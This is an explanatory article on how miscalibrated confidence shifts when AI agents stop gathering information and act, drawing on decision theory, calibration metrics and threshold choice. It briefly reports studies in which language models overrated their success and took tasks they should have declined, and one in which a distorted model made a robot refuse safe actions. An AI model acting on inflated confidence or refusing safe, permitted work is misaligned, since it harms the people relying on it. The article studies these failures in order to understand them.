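# How Miscalibrated Confidence Changes When AI Agents Stop Gathering Information and Act

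## Stopping as a decision: the value of information and the meaning of calibration

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps, using tools to search, run code, edit files or message the person it works for. At nearly every step, it can either act on the information it has or gather more first. Gathering more takes time, money and sometimes a person's attention, but acting on a wrong belief can do much more harm, so neither choice is always right. Statisticians and economists worked out what the choice depends on long before such agents existed. The central quantity in their theory is the value of information, which an agent has to calculate from its own probabilities. It therefore matters whether the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely turn out to be true.

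### What a test is worth

Suppose a coding agent has just written a patch for a bug. It can ship the patch, run a test, search the documentation, or ask its user whether the new behaviour is what they wanted. Shipping ends the decision, while the other three options only gather information and take time. Shipping a working patch is worth 1, shipping a broken one is worth −3 because someone has to find and undo the damage, and leaving the bug alone is worth 0. If the agent thinks the patch works with probability 0.8, shipping at once has an expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, which is better than leaving the bug alone.

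Suppose the test passes every working patch and half of the broken ones. Out of 100 patches, 20 are broken and the test stops 10 of them. An agent that ships only after a pass avoids those 10 losses of 3, which raises its expected value from 0.2 to 0.5, so the test is worth 0.3. Asking a user who always knows whether the patch works would stop all 20, so the question is worth 0.6. But if running the test lowers the payoff by 0.05 and asking the question lowers it by 0.5, the test has the larger net gain, and the agent should run it first. After a pass, the probability that the patch works is 80/90, or about 0.89, and the question is worth only 0.33. That is less than the 0.5 lost by asking, so the agent should ship, even though one in nine patches that pass is broken.

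Reading the documentation may not improve the agent's decision. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) derives the probability above which acting is better than not acting as C/(C + B), where B is the gain from acting if the hypothesis is true and C is the loss from acting if it is false. For the patch, this gives 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. If an hour of reading could only move the agent's confidence from 0.8 to 0.76 or 0.84, the agent would ship the patch either way, so the reading would not improve the decision however much the agent learned. The stopping threshold, the confidence at which more information is no longer worth gathering, is usually higher. If the agent's only other option is to ask the question, at a loss of 0.5, the stopping threshold is about 0.83.

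The general definition has the same shape as the example. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, state it for a language model that must decide whether to put a question to its user. Write b for the agent's beliefs about the unknown state θ, and U(θ, a) for what action a is worth in that state. Acting now is worth

V(b) = maxₐ Σ_θ b(θ) U(θ, a).

A question or test q has possible results y, each of which would change the beliefs to b_y. Its value of information is the expected value of the best action after learning the result, minus the value of the best action now:

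VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b).

The stopping rule is therefore that the agent should continue while some available q has a value above its cost, and otherwise take the best action. Premature action means stopping when another step was worth more than its cost, and stalling means continuing when no further step was.

Everything in the formula except the payoffs is one of the agent's beliefs. The agent needs a probability that the patch works, a probability for each test result, and an estimate of what each result would show. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the language model generates all of these itself. It generates a distribution over what the user might want, predicts the user's answers, and then updates the distribution for each predicted answer. An error in any of these estimates can change when the agent stops.

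### From naval gunnery to decision analysis

The idea that a test should end when the evidence is good enough, rather than at a sample size fixed beforehand, arose during the Second World War. The QuantEcon lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts how the US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs for a set number of rounds, perhaps a thousand. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that a seasoned ordnance officer would often see after a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis, then statisticians at Columbia University, could not fully solve the problem and took it to Abraham Wald.

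Wald published the approach in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After every observation, the experimenter accepts the hypothesis, rejects it or observes again. The experimenter continues while the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than the other, lies between two bounds. Wald set the bounds from the error rates the experimenter would tolerate, without considering the time or money each observation takes. With a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting the hypothesis and a 10% chance of wrongly accepting it, the bounds are 18 and about 0.105.

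Later work recast the problem in terms of losses, including a loss for each observation. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* works through a case in which either kind of mistake carries a loss of 25 and each observation a loss of 1.25. The best rule is to keep sampling while the probability of the second hypothesis is between 0.256 and 0.794. In 500 simulated runs, this rule took an average of 2.82 observations and reached the right answer 80% of the time. Doubling the loss per observation made decisions quicker and less accurate, and at 12.5 or more no observation is worth taking at any level of belief. A good rule should accept more errors when observations carry a larger loss, so an agent's error rate alone is not enough to establish that it stopped too soon.

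Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) valued a sample by how much it was expected to improve the decision that followed. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) made the related point that the value of information depends on the stakes as well as the probabilities. Dong and colleagues cite both works for the concept of the value of information.

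### Good's theorem and its limits

If information costs nothing, can it ever be wise to refuse it? The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that, under certain assumptions, it cannot. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof and shows that the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson had anticipated it in 1931. (Frank Ramsey had a version too, in a note he never published.)

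The proof is that an agent that sees the test result before acting can choose the best action for each possible result, while an agent that doesn't must choose one action for all of them. The agent that sees the result could still choose the same action every time, so looking cannot lower the expected value, and it raises it whenever some possible result would change the choice. In the patch example, shipping contributes 0.5 to the expected value from the cases where the test passes and −0.3 from those where it fails. Without the test, the agent ships in both cases, for a total of 0.2. With the test, it ships only if the test passes, so it keeps the 0.5 and replaces the −0.3 with 0.

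The result depends heavily on its assumptions, which Pettigrew (2024) lists in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*: the agent maximises expected utility, it updates by Bayes' rule, and what it learns is true and is exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive answers. Gathering the information must also not change the facts that the decision depends on, as a test that wrote to the live database would. Philosophers still disagree about how widely the result applies. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, holds that the unqualified conclusion is plainly false and re-examines the proof's assumptions.

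In one of Pettigrew's examples, the answers overlap and an agent that learns from them always loses. There are four equally likely states, numbered 1 to 4, and the agent may bet on odd or on even, winning 4 or losing 6. Without evidence it sensibly declines both bets. The evidence narrows the states to three: the true one and its two neighbours, counting 4 and 1 as neighbours. Both neighbours have the opposite parity to the true state, so an agent that updates only on the content of the evidence bets the wrong way in every state and loses 6. If it had also considered why it received that evidence and not some other, it could have worked out the state exactly.

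Even where all the assumptions hold, Good's result concerns what the agent expects, based on the probabilities it held before looking. One limit is that true evidence can still mislead in a single case. In another of Pettigrew's cases, a person who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely would stay indoors. After learning, correctly, that it will not rain, the person goes out and is worse off because it is windy. The theorem shows only that such cases do not outweigh the others on average.

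The second matters more for what follows, because the average is taken with the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose a free test is no better than a coin toss, but the agent trusts it enough to hold back the patch whenever the test fails. The agent now ships half the time, and its true average falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The agent still calculates that it has gained, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

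### Looking one step ahead

Under the definition above, a test's value depends only on what the agent could do if it acted straight afterwards. Decision theorists call this a myopic analysis. A full analysis would consider every sequence of tests, with each choice depending on earlier results, but Heckerman and colleagues point out that the number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests. So designers usually have the agent look one step ahead, act or test accordingly, and then repeat the calculation.

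The shortcut of looking one step ahead fails when pieces of information are valuable only in combination. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) gives a small example, adapted here to debugging. A bug has two possible causes, equally likely. Fixing the right one gains 1, fixing the wrong one loses 3, and leaving both alone is worth 0. Two independent checks are available, and each points to the true cause three times out of four. After one check, the likelier cause has a probability of 0.75, so fixing it is worth 0.75 − 3 × 0.25 = 0, the same as doing nothing. Two checks agree on the true cause with probability 9/16 and on the wrong one with probability 1/16. If the agent acts only when they agree, the pair is worth 9/16 − 3/16 = 0.375. Even after deducting 0.1 per check, running both is worth 0.175, but an agent looking one step ahead runs neither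 because the first check has no value by itself.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) explains why a small piece of information can be worthless when a larger one is not, an observation it credits to Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz in 1984. Each action is best over a region of beliefs. If an agent's beliefs are well inside that region, a small piece of information has no value because it doesn't change which action is best, but a larger one may change it.

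Repeating a single noisy measurement can have the same effect. In *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, Tolpin and Shimony (2009) construct a choice between an option of known value and an uncertain one that the agent can measure only very roughly. One measurement alone is not worth making, so the one-step rule stops at once, even though several in a row would be worthwhile. They instead calculate the net value of any number of repeated measurements of one option, make only the first, and then recalculate. In simulations with two options and at most five measurements, this improved the result by up to 0.30 on a scale with a maximum of 0.5.

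If the probabilities are correct, the one-step rule can understate the value of continuing but never overstate it, because the agent is always free to act after the first result. Its only mistakes about stopping are therefore to act too early. How often these mistakes matter depends on the task. Heckerman and colleagues cite a 1968 study of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease, in which looking only one step ahead did not significantly harm accuracy. The method of Dong and colleagues also looks only one question ahead, and it equalled or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. The rule may work less well in debugging, where two clues often mean little until combined.

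### Calibration, discrimination and how to measure them

In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) call a predictor perfectly calibrated if, for every value v it states, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases where it states v. They show why this helps with the example of an umbrella. If carrying one on a dry day is a loss of 0.1 and going without on a wet day is a loss of 0.9, carrying it minimizes expected loss whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. This rule works even if the forecast isn't the best possible, because anyone relying on a calibrated forecast alone can treat its numbers as the real chances. An agent that compares its confidence with a threshold also relies on calibration.

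Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank successes above failures, regardless of the scores' absolute values. An agent can have good discrimination without good calibration, or the reverse, and the common measures depend on the two to different degrees.

Suppose an agent writes ten patches. It gives five of them a 0.9 probability of working, and four of those work. It gives the other five 0.6, and two of those work. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual share of successes, weighted by group size. The gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so the ECE is 0.15. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A patch rated 0.9 has a squared difference of 0.01 if it works and 0.81 if it fails, and the mean over all ten patches is 0.225. Lower is better for both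 measures. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. The six successes and four failures form 24 pairs, of which 12 are in the right order and 10 are tied, so the AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. A perfect ranking scores 1, and one no better than chance scores 0.5.

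The table compares this agent with three others that rate the same ten patches.

| Stated probability that the patch works | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five (four work), 0.6 for five (two work) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 for the same two groups | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for all ten | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 for the six that work, 0.95 for the four that do not | 0.39 | 0.36 | 1 |

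The agent in the last row ranks the patches perfectly, but it would still ship all ten because every score is far above the 0.75 cut-off. It would not ask its user about any of them either, because at a confidence of 0.95 it values a fully reliable answer at only 0.15. Someone who knew how it assigns scores could fix this by moving the cut-off to 0.97.

Gopalan and Hu object to ECE because a tiny change in the predictions can change it greatly. If the agent in the third row stated 0.601 for the patches that work and 0.599 for the others, its ECE would jump from 0 to 0.48, because every patch scored 0.601 would work and every patch scored 0.599 would fail. Researchers therefore pool nearby scores into bins, and the measured ECE depends partly on how they choose the bins. Calibration is also an average over all cases, so an agent can be calibrated over its patches as a whole but badly overconfident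 about the few that touch a database.

The third row shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee good decisions about when to ask. Gopalan and Hu note that a predictor which always states the average is perfectly calibrated, and here the average, or base rate, is 0.6. Rescaling can't improve this predictor, since it has only one number to rescale. Suppose an agent uses it to decide when to ask the all-knowing user, and each question deducts 0.5 from the agent's total. The agent values a question at 0.6 for every patch, so it asks about all ten, ships the six that work and ends with 6 − 5 = 1. The agent in the second row values a question at 0.6 for the patches it rates 0.8, but at only 0.4 for those it rates 0.4. It asks about the five patches it rates 0.8, ships the four that work, drops the rest and ends with 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. If each question deducts 0.7 instead, neither agent asks. The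 base-rate agent then ships nothing and ends with 0, while the other ships the five patches it rates 0.8, including a broken one, and ends with 1.

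## How a wrong probability of being right moves the stopping point

A simple argument links overconfidence in the current answer to premature action:

1. The agent keeps gathering information only while the information seems worth more than it costs.
2. It judges that worth from its own beliefs, chiefly its probability that the current answer is right.
3. The surer it is of the answer, the less another check seems worth, because the check seems less likely to catch a mistake.
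4. So an overconfident agent puts too low a value on checking and acts too soon.

An underconfident agent makes the opposite mistake, overvaluing checks and continuing to check when it should act. The argument is valid, but each of its premises fails in some cases. Some agents do not act on their own judgments, some misjudge the check rather than the answer, and greater confidence sometimes makes a check more valuable. The argument also establishes only the direction of the mistake. How much harm the mistake does depends on the stakes and on where the stopping threshold lies.

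### One patch, three errors

A coding agent has finished a patch. Shipping it is worth 1 if it is correct and −4 if it is wrong, and not shipping is worth 0. A test that is always right costs 0.2. If the patch is correct with probability p, the agent's options are worth:

- ship now: p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4
- test first, and ship only if the patch passes: p − 0.2
- drop the patch: 0

Testing is better than shipping when p − 0.2 is greater than 5p − 4, so the stopping threshold is p = 0.95, and the agent should test below it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the general form for an agent that can either act or hand the decision to a person. The threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from asking to the loss from an error, which here is 1 − 0.2/4 = 0.95.

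The table shows three agents with wrong beliefs. The true probability is the share of patches of this kind that are correct.

| Agent's probability | True probability | What the agent does | Best choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.73 | ships | test | 0.88 |
| 0.73 | 0.97 | tests | ship | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | tests | test | 0 |

The overconfident agent in the top row ships a patch with an expected value of −0.35 when testing would have been worth 0.53, a loss of 0.88. If the believed and true probabilities are swapped, the agent is underconfident by the same 0.24 but loses only 0.08, because testing is worth 0.77 and shipping would have been worth 0.85. The agent that believes its probability of being right is 0.90 is further from the truth than either of them but loses nothing, because it runs the test, as it would if it knew the true probability.

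Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. An error in the probability causes no loss unless it changes the decision, in which case the loss is the distance between the true probability and the threshold, multiplied by the stakes. In the patch example the stakes are 4, the sum of the 3.8 that testing saves when the patch is wrong and the 0.2 it wastes when the patch is right. The loss in the top row is therefore 4 × (0.95 − 0.73) = 0.88. The agent's own probability affects the loss only by falling above or below the threshold, so believing 0.96 would have caused the same loss as believing 0.999.

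The two errors differ so much because the threshold is close to 1. The true probability can exceed 0.95 by at most 0.05, and a needless test never loses more than 0.2. But the true probability can also be far below 0.95, and then skipping the test can lose much more. The test also shows an underconfident agent that its patch works, while an overconfident agent skips the test that would have revealed its mistake.

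Higher stakes make some overconfident agents test, but they increase the expected loss of those that still don't. If a wrong patch costs 40 and the test still costs 0.2, the threshold rises to 0.995, so the agent that believes 0.97 now tests and loses nothing from its overconfidence. But an agent that believes 0.999 when the truth is 0.73 ships anyway, and on average loses 10.6 more than if it had tested.

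Over many patches, even a small bias raises the average cost, because some patches will lie close enough to the threshold for the bias to change the decision. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if all of an agent's estimates are off by the same amount, its expected cost rises with the size of the error in either direction. Suppose the true probabilities range evenly from 0.5 to 1. An agent that overrates every patch by 0.1 wrongly ships those between 0.85 and 0.95, for an average loss of 0.04 per patch. Overrating them by 0.2 quadruples the loss to 0.16, because the agent wrongly ships twice as many patches and the average loss on each is twice as large. An agent that underrates every patch by 0.1 already tests all of them, for an average loss of 0.01, so underrating them by 0.2 doesn't increase the loss.

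### When underconfidence costs more

Higher confidence makes a check seem less valuable only to an agent that would otherwise ship. Without a test, the agent in the example should ship when p is above 0.8 and drop the patch when p is below 0.8. Above 0.8, the test is worth 4(1 − p) before subtracting its cost, so its value falls as confidence rises. Below 0.8, the test is worth p before subtracting its cost, because it can rescue a good patch that the agent would have dropped, so its value rises with confidence. When p is below 0.2, the test is worth less than it costs, and the agent should drop the patch untested.

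There are therefore two thresholds. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set them out for doctors, with one between withholding treatment and testing, and the other between testing and treating without a test. An agent that gives its patch a 0.15 probability of being right, when the true probability is 0.97, abandons a patch worth 0.85. This agent is underconfident, but it stops too early just as the overconfident agent in the table does, and its loss is almost as large. Conversely, an agent that believes the probability is 0.3 when it is really 0.1 tests a patch it should have dropped, so its overconfidence prolongs the work.

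Underconfidence can also do more harm than overconfidence when an agent chooses between testing and shipping, if mistakes do little damage and checking is burdensome. Suppose a wrong patch reduces the payoff by only 1, because the user can undo it easily, and asking the user, who always knows the answer, reduces it by 0.4. The agent should now ship when its probability of being right is above 0.6. If it estimates that probability at 0.95 when it is actually 0.55, it ships for an expected payoff of 0.10 when asking would have yielded 0.15, and loses 0.05. If it estimates 0.55 when the probability is actually 0.95, it asks for an expected payoff of 0.55 when shipping would have yielded 0.90, and loses 0.35, seven times as much.

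*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured a loss of this kind in a simulation. A language model predicted what would happen when a robot arm pushed a cube past an object that it had to avoid, and the robot went ahead only if the predicted probability of a hazard was below a fixed threshold. The model's probabilities were accurate until the researchers trained it further on a judge's verdicts about which of two outcomes was closer to what had happened. The judge was truthful, but the training method treated winning a comparison as evidence that an outcome was probable. After this training, the model assigned 33 to 43 percentage points more probability to outcomes that never occurred in the simulated cases.

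Many of those outcomes were hazards, so the robot refused safe pushes. On a scale where a successful push is worth 1, it gained about 0.03 less per decision than a model that learned from the same verdicts with a method that accounted for how the judge decided. When Shi and colleagues removed the physically impossible outcomes from the list, the average loss fell below 0.01, although much of the distortion remained. A larger penalty for hazards could even make the excess caution beneficial.

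### Do agents act on their confidence?

The argument also requires the agent's confidence to govern what it does, as confidence appears to do in people. *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making* reports that the more confident people were, the less often they chose to look at the evidence again, even after allowing for their accuracy and speed. In *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, people with a little knowledge of the diseases they were diagnosing sought more information 15 percentage points less often than people with none, and 22 points less often than people with more. Still, *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* notes that little evidence directly addresses how distorted confidence affects people's search for information.

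Researchers can test this more directly in language models, because they can alter a model's confidence from inside. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, multiple-choice questions that it could decline to answer. They found a pattern in its internal activity that separated confident from unconfident answers, then added or subtracted that pattern while the model worked. The model declined 66.5% of the questions under the largest reduction in confidence they tested, and 7.0% when they raised its confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from changes in the confidence itself and about a quarter from changes in how the model used it.

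The model had learned nothing new in between. Its wrong answers rose from about 14% of all questions to 43%, and its right answers from about 20% to 50%. The extra confidence would therefore have helped overall only if the harm from a wrong answer was no greater than roughly the benefit from a right one.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and charged $1 for failure, and asked them to estimate their probability of success before each decision. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high, so the models accepted contracts they should have refused. This is almost exactly the mechanism in the argument, except that the models could only accept or decline and had no test to run.

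Newer models fit the premise better. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in three fields, including kidney disease screening. For the most capable models, a single inferred degree of belief per case predicted most of the responses well. These models also acted close to the thresholds the researchers had set, while weaker models deviated from them and often required a higher probability when the same choice was framed as a bet. The study tested only single decisions, and an agent that stops and starts over a long task may be less consistent.

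The evidence against the premise mostly concerns the threshold. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that several leading models hardly ever declined to answer, even when the penalty for an error was 100 times the reward for being right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that a model's estimate of its own accuracy did not predict how accurate it had to be before it would act without a person. Higher confidence can therefore make a model more likely to act, consistent with the argument, even if the confidence at which it acts depends little on the penalties and rewards. Better probabilities alone will not correct the stopping point of such a model.

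Beliefs other than the probability of being right also affect when an agent stops. An agent whose confidence in its patch is exactly right can still stop too soon if it then overrates the evidence from one weak test.

### Choosing a threshold when the scores may be off

Shi and colleagues recovered their robot's losses by moving the threshold, but they needed the true hazard frequencies to do it. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, ask what to do when all you know is a limit on how wrong the scores might be. They consider doctors who treat a patient when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold, and define regret as how much worse that threshold performs than the best one in hindsight.

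The paper proves that the standard threshold leaves no regret when calibration is perfect. Regret here is measured only against other thresholds for the same scores, so even an agent that assigns every patch the base rate as its probability of being correct has no regret.

When calibration is imperfect, the regret depends on the stakes as well as the calibration error. In an example adapted from the same paper, an agent is certain of every patch, but only 95% of them work. If a working patch gains 1 and a broken one loses 4, shipping every patch gains 0.75 on average. If a broken patch loses 19, the average is 0. If it loses 99, the average is −4, and the agent would have done better to ship nothing. In general, if the agent is certain of every patch, a share α of them fail, and a broken patch loses m − 1, the regret is at least αm − 1.

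Gopalan and Hu give an upper limit on the loss from miscalibration. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, someone who treats the scores as true probabilities loses at most twice the expected calibration error, compared with the best use of the same scores. The limit grows in proportion to the range of the payoffs, so a small calibration error doesn't rule out a large loss when an agent can do serious damage. In the example with a cost of 99, that range is 100, so a calibration error of 0.05 guarantees only that the loss is at most 10.

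Rothblum and Yona choose the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret. For the patch, the threshold stays at 0.95 as long as no score is off by more than 0.05. It rises to 0.98 if scores may be off by up to 0.08, and to 1 if they may be off by up to 0.10, which means the agent should always test.

Probabilities cannot exceed 1, so a score of 0.96 that may be off by 0.08 means a true probability between 0.88 and 1. Shipping could lose up to 4 × 0.07 = 0.28, while testing could waste at most 0.2, so testing is safer. At a score of 0.98, the worst cases are equal. If the designers know only the average error, the rule is stricter, because the average can be small even when a few errors are large. The threshold for the patch then reaches 1 at an average error of about 0.053.

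Caution can also mean acting sooner. If a treatment is worth giving at a true risk of 5% and the predictions may be off by 8 percentage points, the same method lowers the threshold to a predicted risk of 2%, because leaving a sick patient untreated is the worse mistake.

Rothblum and Yona tested their thresholds on data from 2,159 patients with traumatic brain injuries, using a model that predicted death within six months. The cautious thresholds improved decisions when the model had been trained on few patients, but assuming a large error made decisions considerably worse when it had been trained on many. Designers of AI agents face the same trade-off, because a threshold that assumes too much error makes the agent run unnecessary tests.

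### The loss that recalibration leaves

The more obvious remedy is recalibration, which replaces each score with the actual success rate among past cases that received it. If 90% of the patches scored 0.97 work, the score becomes 0.90. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that applying the original threshold to recalibrated scores gives the best decisions possible from the scores alone. Moving the threshold works equally well, as long as higher scores never go with lower success rates.

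But cases with the same score can have different chances of being right. Suppose an agent gives a group of patches a recalibrated score of 0.96, and 96% of them work. Nine in ten are routine changes that always work, and the rest touch a database and work only 60% of the time. The agent ships them all because 0.96 is above the 0.95 threshold. For each database patch, shipping is worth −1 and testing is worth 0.4, so the agent loses 1.4, or 0.14 per patch averaged over the whole group. Adjusting the scores further can't remove this loss, because any rule that changes 0.96 to another number changes it for both kinds of patch.

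Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure such hidden differences by the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score. It does not fix the cost to decisions exactly, but it does limit it. Write G for the grouping loss, c for the recalibrated score, t for the threshold and U for the stakes. When c is at least t, the remaining loss is at least

U × [G − (1 − c)(c − t)], or zero if that is negative,

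and at most

(U/2) × [√(G + (c − t)²) − (c − t)].

For the group of patches, G is 0.0144, so the loss is between 0.056 and 0.22. Hidden differences do the most harm when the score is close to the threshold, because even a modest difference then puts some cases on the other side. If the routine patches worked 70% of the time and the database patches 60%, the agent would correctly test them all.

Using the brain-injury data, Rothblum and Yona tested a model without giving it data on whether patients had been short of oxygen before or at admission. The model was well calibrated over all patients, but much less so for those who had been short of oxygen. For that group, using the model with some thresholds gave worse decisions than using no model.

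Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested their theory on six language models and 14 collections of text, where the decision was whether to flag a passage as hate speech. Expected calibration error and similar measures predicted very poorly how much recalibration would improve the decisions. An estimate that also included the threshold and the stakes explained 88% of the variation in improvement. Elaborate recalibration methods did no better than a simple one. Further training produced larger gains, as did a second model that took both the text and the first model's score as input. Recalibrating separately within groups of similar texts produced smaller gains but took far less computing.

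## Overrating the evidence: why one passing test can end the search

An agent that correctly gives its patch a 0.6 probability of working can still ship too soon if it overrates the evidence from a weak test and treats a pass as close to proof.

At first, overconfidence in an answer and overconfidence in the evidence have opposite effects on the decision to gather information. A chapter of *Essays on Information Collection* (Mayskaya, 2017), written with Marcelo Fernandez, uses a judge as an example. A judge who is too sure of the verdict beforehand has too little reason to hold a trial, while one who overrates what a trial reveals has too much. The difference doesn't last, because a judge's belief after one piece of evidence is the starting point for the next. Once the second judge has heard some testimony and overrated it, that judge is also too sure of the verdict.

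Mayskaya proves that a judge who overrates evidence will pay more for it when the only choice is to accept or refuse a fixed amount. But an AI agent can usually stop after any test, so overrating the evidence can make the search look more worthwhile before it starts and still end it too soon.

### An agent that overrates a noisy signal

*Imposing commitment to rein in overconfidence in learning* (Fernandez, Mayskaya and Nikandrova, 2024) analyzes what happens when the agent can stop at any time. The agent has to guess which of two equally likely states is true. A right guess is worth 1 and a wrong guess 0. Before guessing, it can watch a signal x that starts at zero and drifts up by 1 per unit of time in one state and down by 1 in the other. Random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time obscures the drift, and watching costs c per unit of time. The agent understands all of this except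 the noise, whose variance it takes to be 1/η. An agent with η = 1 is right about the signal's precision, one with η = 3 thinks the signal is three times as precise as it is, and one with η = 1/3 thinks it is a third as precise.

The size of the agent's error is easiest to see in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). After time t, x has a normal distribution with variance t, centred on t in one state and −t in the other. Bayes' rule then gives the log-odds of the upward state as 2x, however long the agent has watched. The agent uses a variance of t/η instead and arrives at 2ηx. Its log-odds are always η times too large, so at the moment it stops,

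true log-odds = believed log-odds / η.

The best rule, given what the agent believes, is to stop when its probability for the likelier state reaches a level p that solves

2η/c = p/(1 − p) − (1 − p)/p + 2 ln(p/(1 − p)).

Let c be 0.2, so each unit of time spent watching subtracts a fifth of the value of a right guess. With η = 1, the left side is 10 and the agent stops at p = 0.865. With η = 3, the left side is 30 and the agent doesn't stop until p = 0.96. Its log-odds are then 3.17, but the true log-odds are a third of that, 1.06, or a probability of only 0.74. The table gives the results for these two agents and for one that underrates the signal.

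| η | Belief at stopping | Guesses that are right | Time the agent expects to watch | Time it watches on average | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 69% | 91% | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.718 |
| 1 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.729 |
| 3 | 96% | 74% | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.691 |

The agent with η = 3 expects a net payoff of 0.86. Guessing at once would give it 0.5, so it values access to the signal at 0.36, while an agent with η = 1 values it at only 0.23. But the η = 3 agent watches the signal for little more than a third as long as the η = 1 agent, and actually gains only 0.19.

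The agent that overrates the signal does about 0.039 worse than the agent that is right about it, and the one that underrates it does about 0.011 worse. Overrating the signal reduces the penalty for watching by 0.085 but lowers accuracy by 0.124. Underrating it raises the penalty by 0.061, but better guesses make up for most of that. An observer who looked only at accuracy would prefer the agent that underrates the signal.

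### Why it stops early

Fernandez and colleagues divide the influence of η into three effects. The first, which they call the cost effect, raises the certainty the agent aims for from 86.5% to 96%, because each unit of watching seems to reveal more. An agent that aimed for 96% and was right about the noise would watch for 1.45 units on average, more than twice the best duration of 0.68.

The second is the oversaturation effect, in which the agent gives too much weight to the evidence it has already seen and so thinks it needs less new evidence. Because it believes the signal is three times as precise as it is, it expects to reach 96% in a third of the time, 0.48 units.

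It actually takes 0.26 units, because of what Fernandez and colleagues call the oversensitivity effect. The agent expects a fairly smooth signal but sees a jagged one. It reads each large swing as strong evidence for one state or the other, rather than concluding that the signal is noisier than it thought, so a swing that is mostly noise takes it over its threshold. This effect arises only because the agent can stop at any moment.

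When two states are equally likely, oversaturation and oversensitivity together always outweigh the cost effect, so the more an agent overrates its evidence, the less accurate it is. When one state is more likely from the start, a little overconfidence can improve accuracy because it makes the agent more willing to gather any evidence at all.

### Fixing the duration in advance

One remedy is to make the agent decide, before it sees any evidence, how long it will watch. Fernandez and colleagues compare this with letting the agent stop when it likes, from the point of view of the principal, the person it makes the guess for. With a fixed duration, the agent pays the whole cost at the start, like a subscriber to a data service, so it has no reason to stop early. Swings in the signal can no longer end the search, but the agent also can't save time when the evidence is clear or take longer when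 it isn't.

Committing to a duration in advance makes an agent that is right about the signal less accurate. At c = 0.2 it would choose a duration of about 0.57 and guess right 77.4% of the time, compared with 86.5% if it could stop freely. The agent with η = 3 chooses almost the same duration, 0.56, because the cost and oversaturation effects nearly cancel. But its accuracy improves, from 74.2% when it can stop freely to 77.3%. Fernandez and colleagues prove that for every c there is one value of η above which the principal should fix the duration. This threshold lies between 1 and π²/4 (about 2.47), and at c = 0.2 it is about 2.24. They suggest that if judges tend to overrate what they hear, this could justify courts setting a timetable before a hearing begins.

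The result assumes that the principal cares only about the guess and does not bear the cost of watching. But a company that runs an AI agent usually pays for its searches and tests. With that cost included, free stopping is better for the principal at η = 3, giving 0.691 compared with 0.661 for a fixed duration. The fixed duration is better only when η is above about 4.5.

The principal must also know η. At c = 0.2, fixing the duration raises accuracy by 3 percentage points if η is 3 but lowers it by 9 if η is 1, so a principal who can't tell which agent it has would need to be fairly sure the agent is overconfident before fixing the duration. A principal who did know η could do better than either arrangement by changing the agent's threshold. If the agent with η = 3 had to continue until it was 99.6% sure, it would stop at the same true log-odds as the agent with η = 1, and so would have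 the same accuracy and average time.

The agent must not learn about η either. This is a strong assumption, since an agent that checked how jagged the signal was could infer the true variance almost immediately. It would then behave like the agent with η = 1 when free to stop, and the principal in the example would have no reason to restrict it. Fernandez and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that overconfident people often ignore evidence of their own overconfidence. They conjecture that if the agent learned slowly, the same effects would persist but be less clear-cut.

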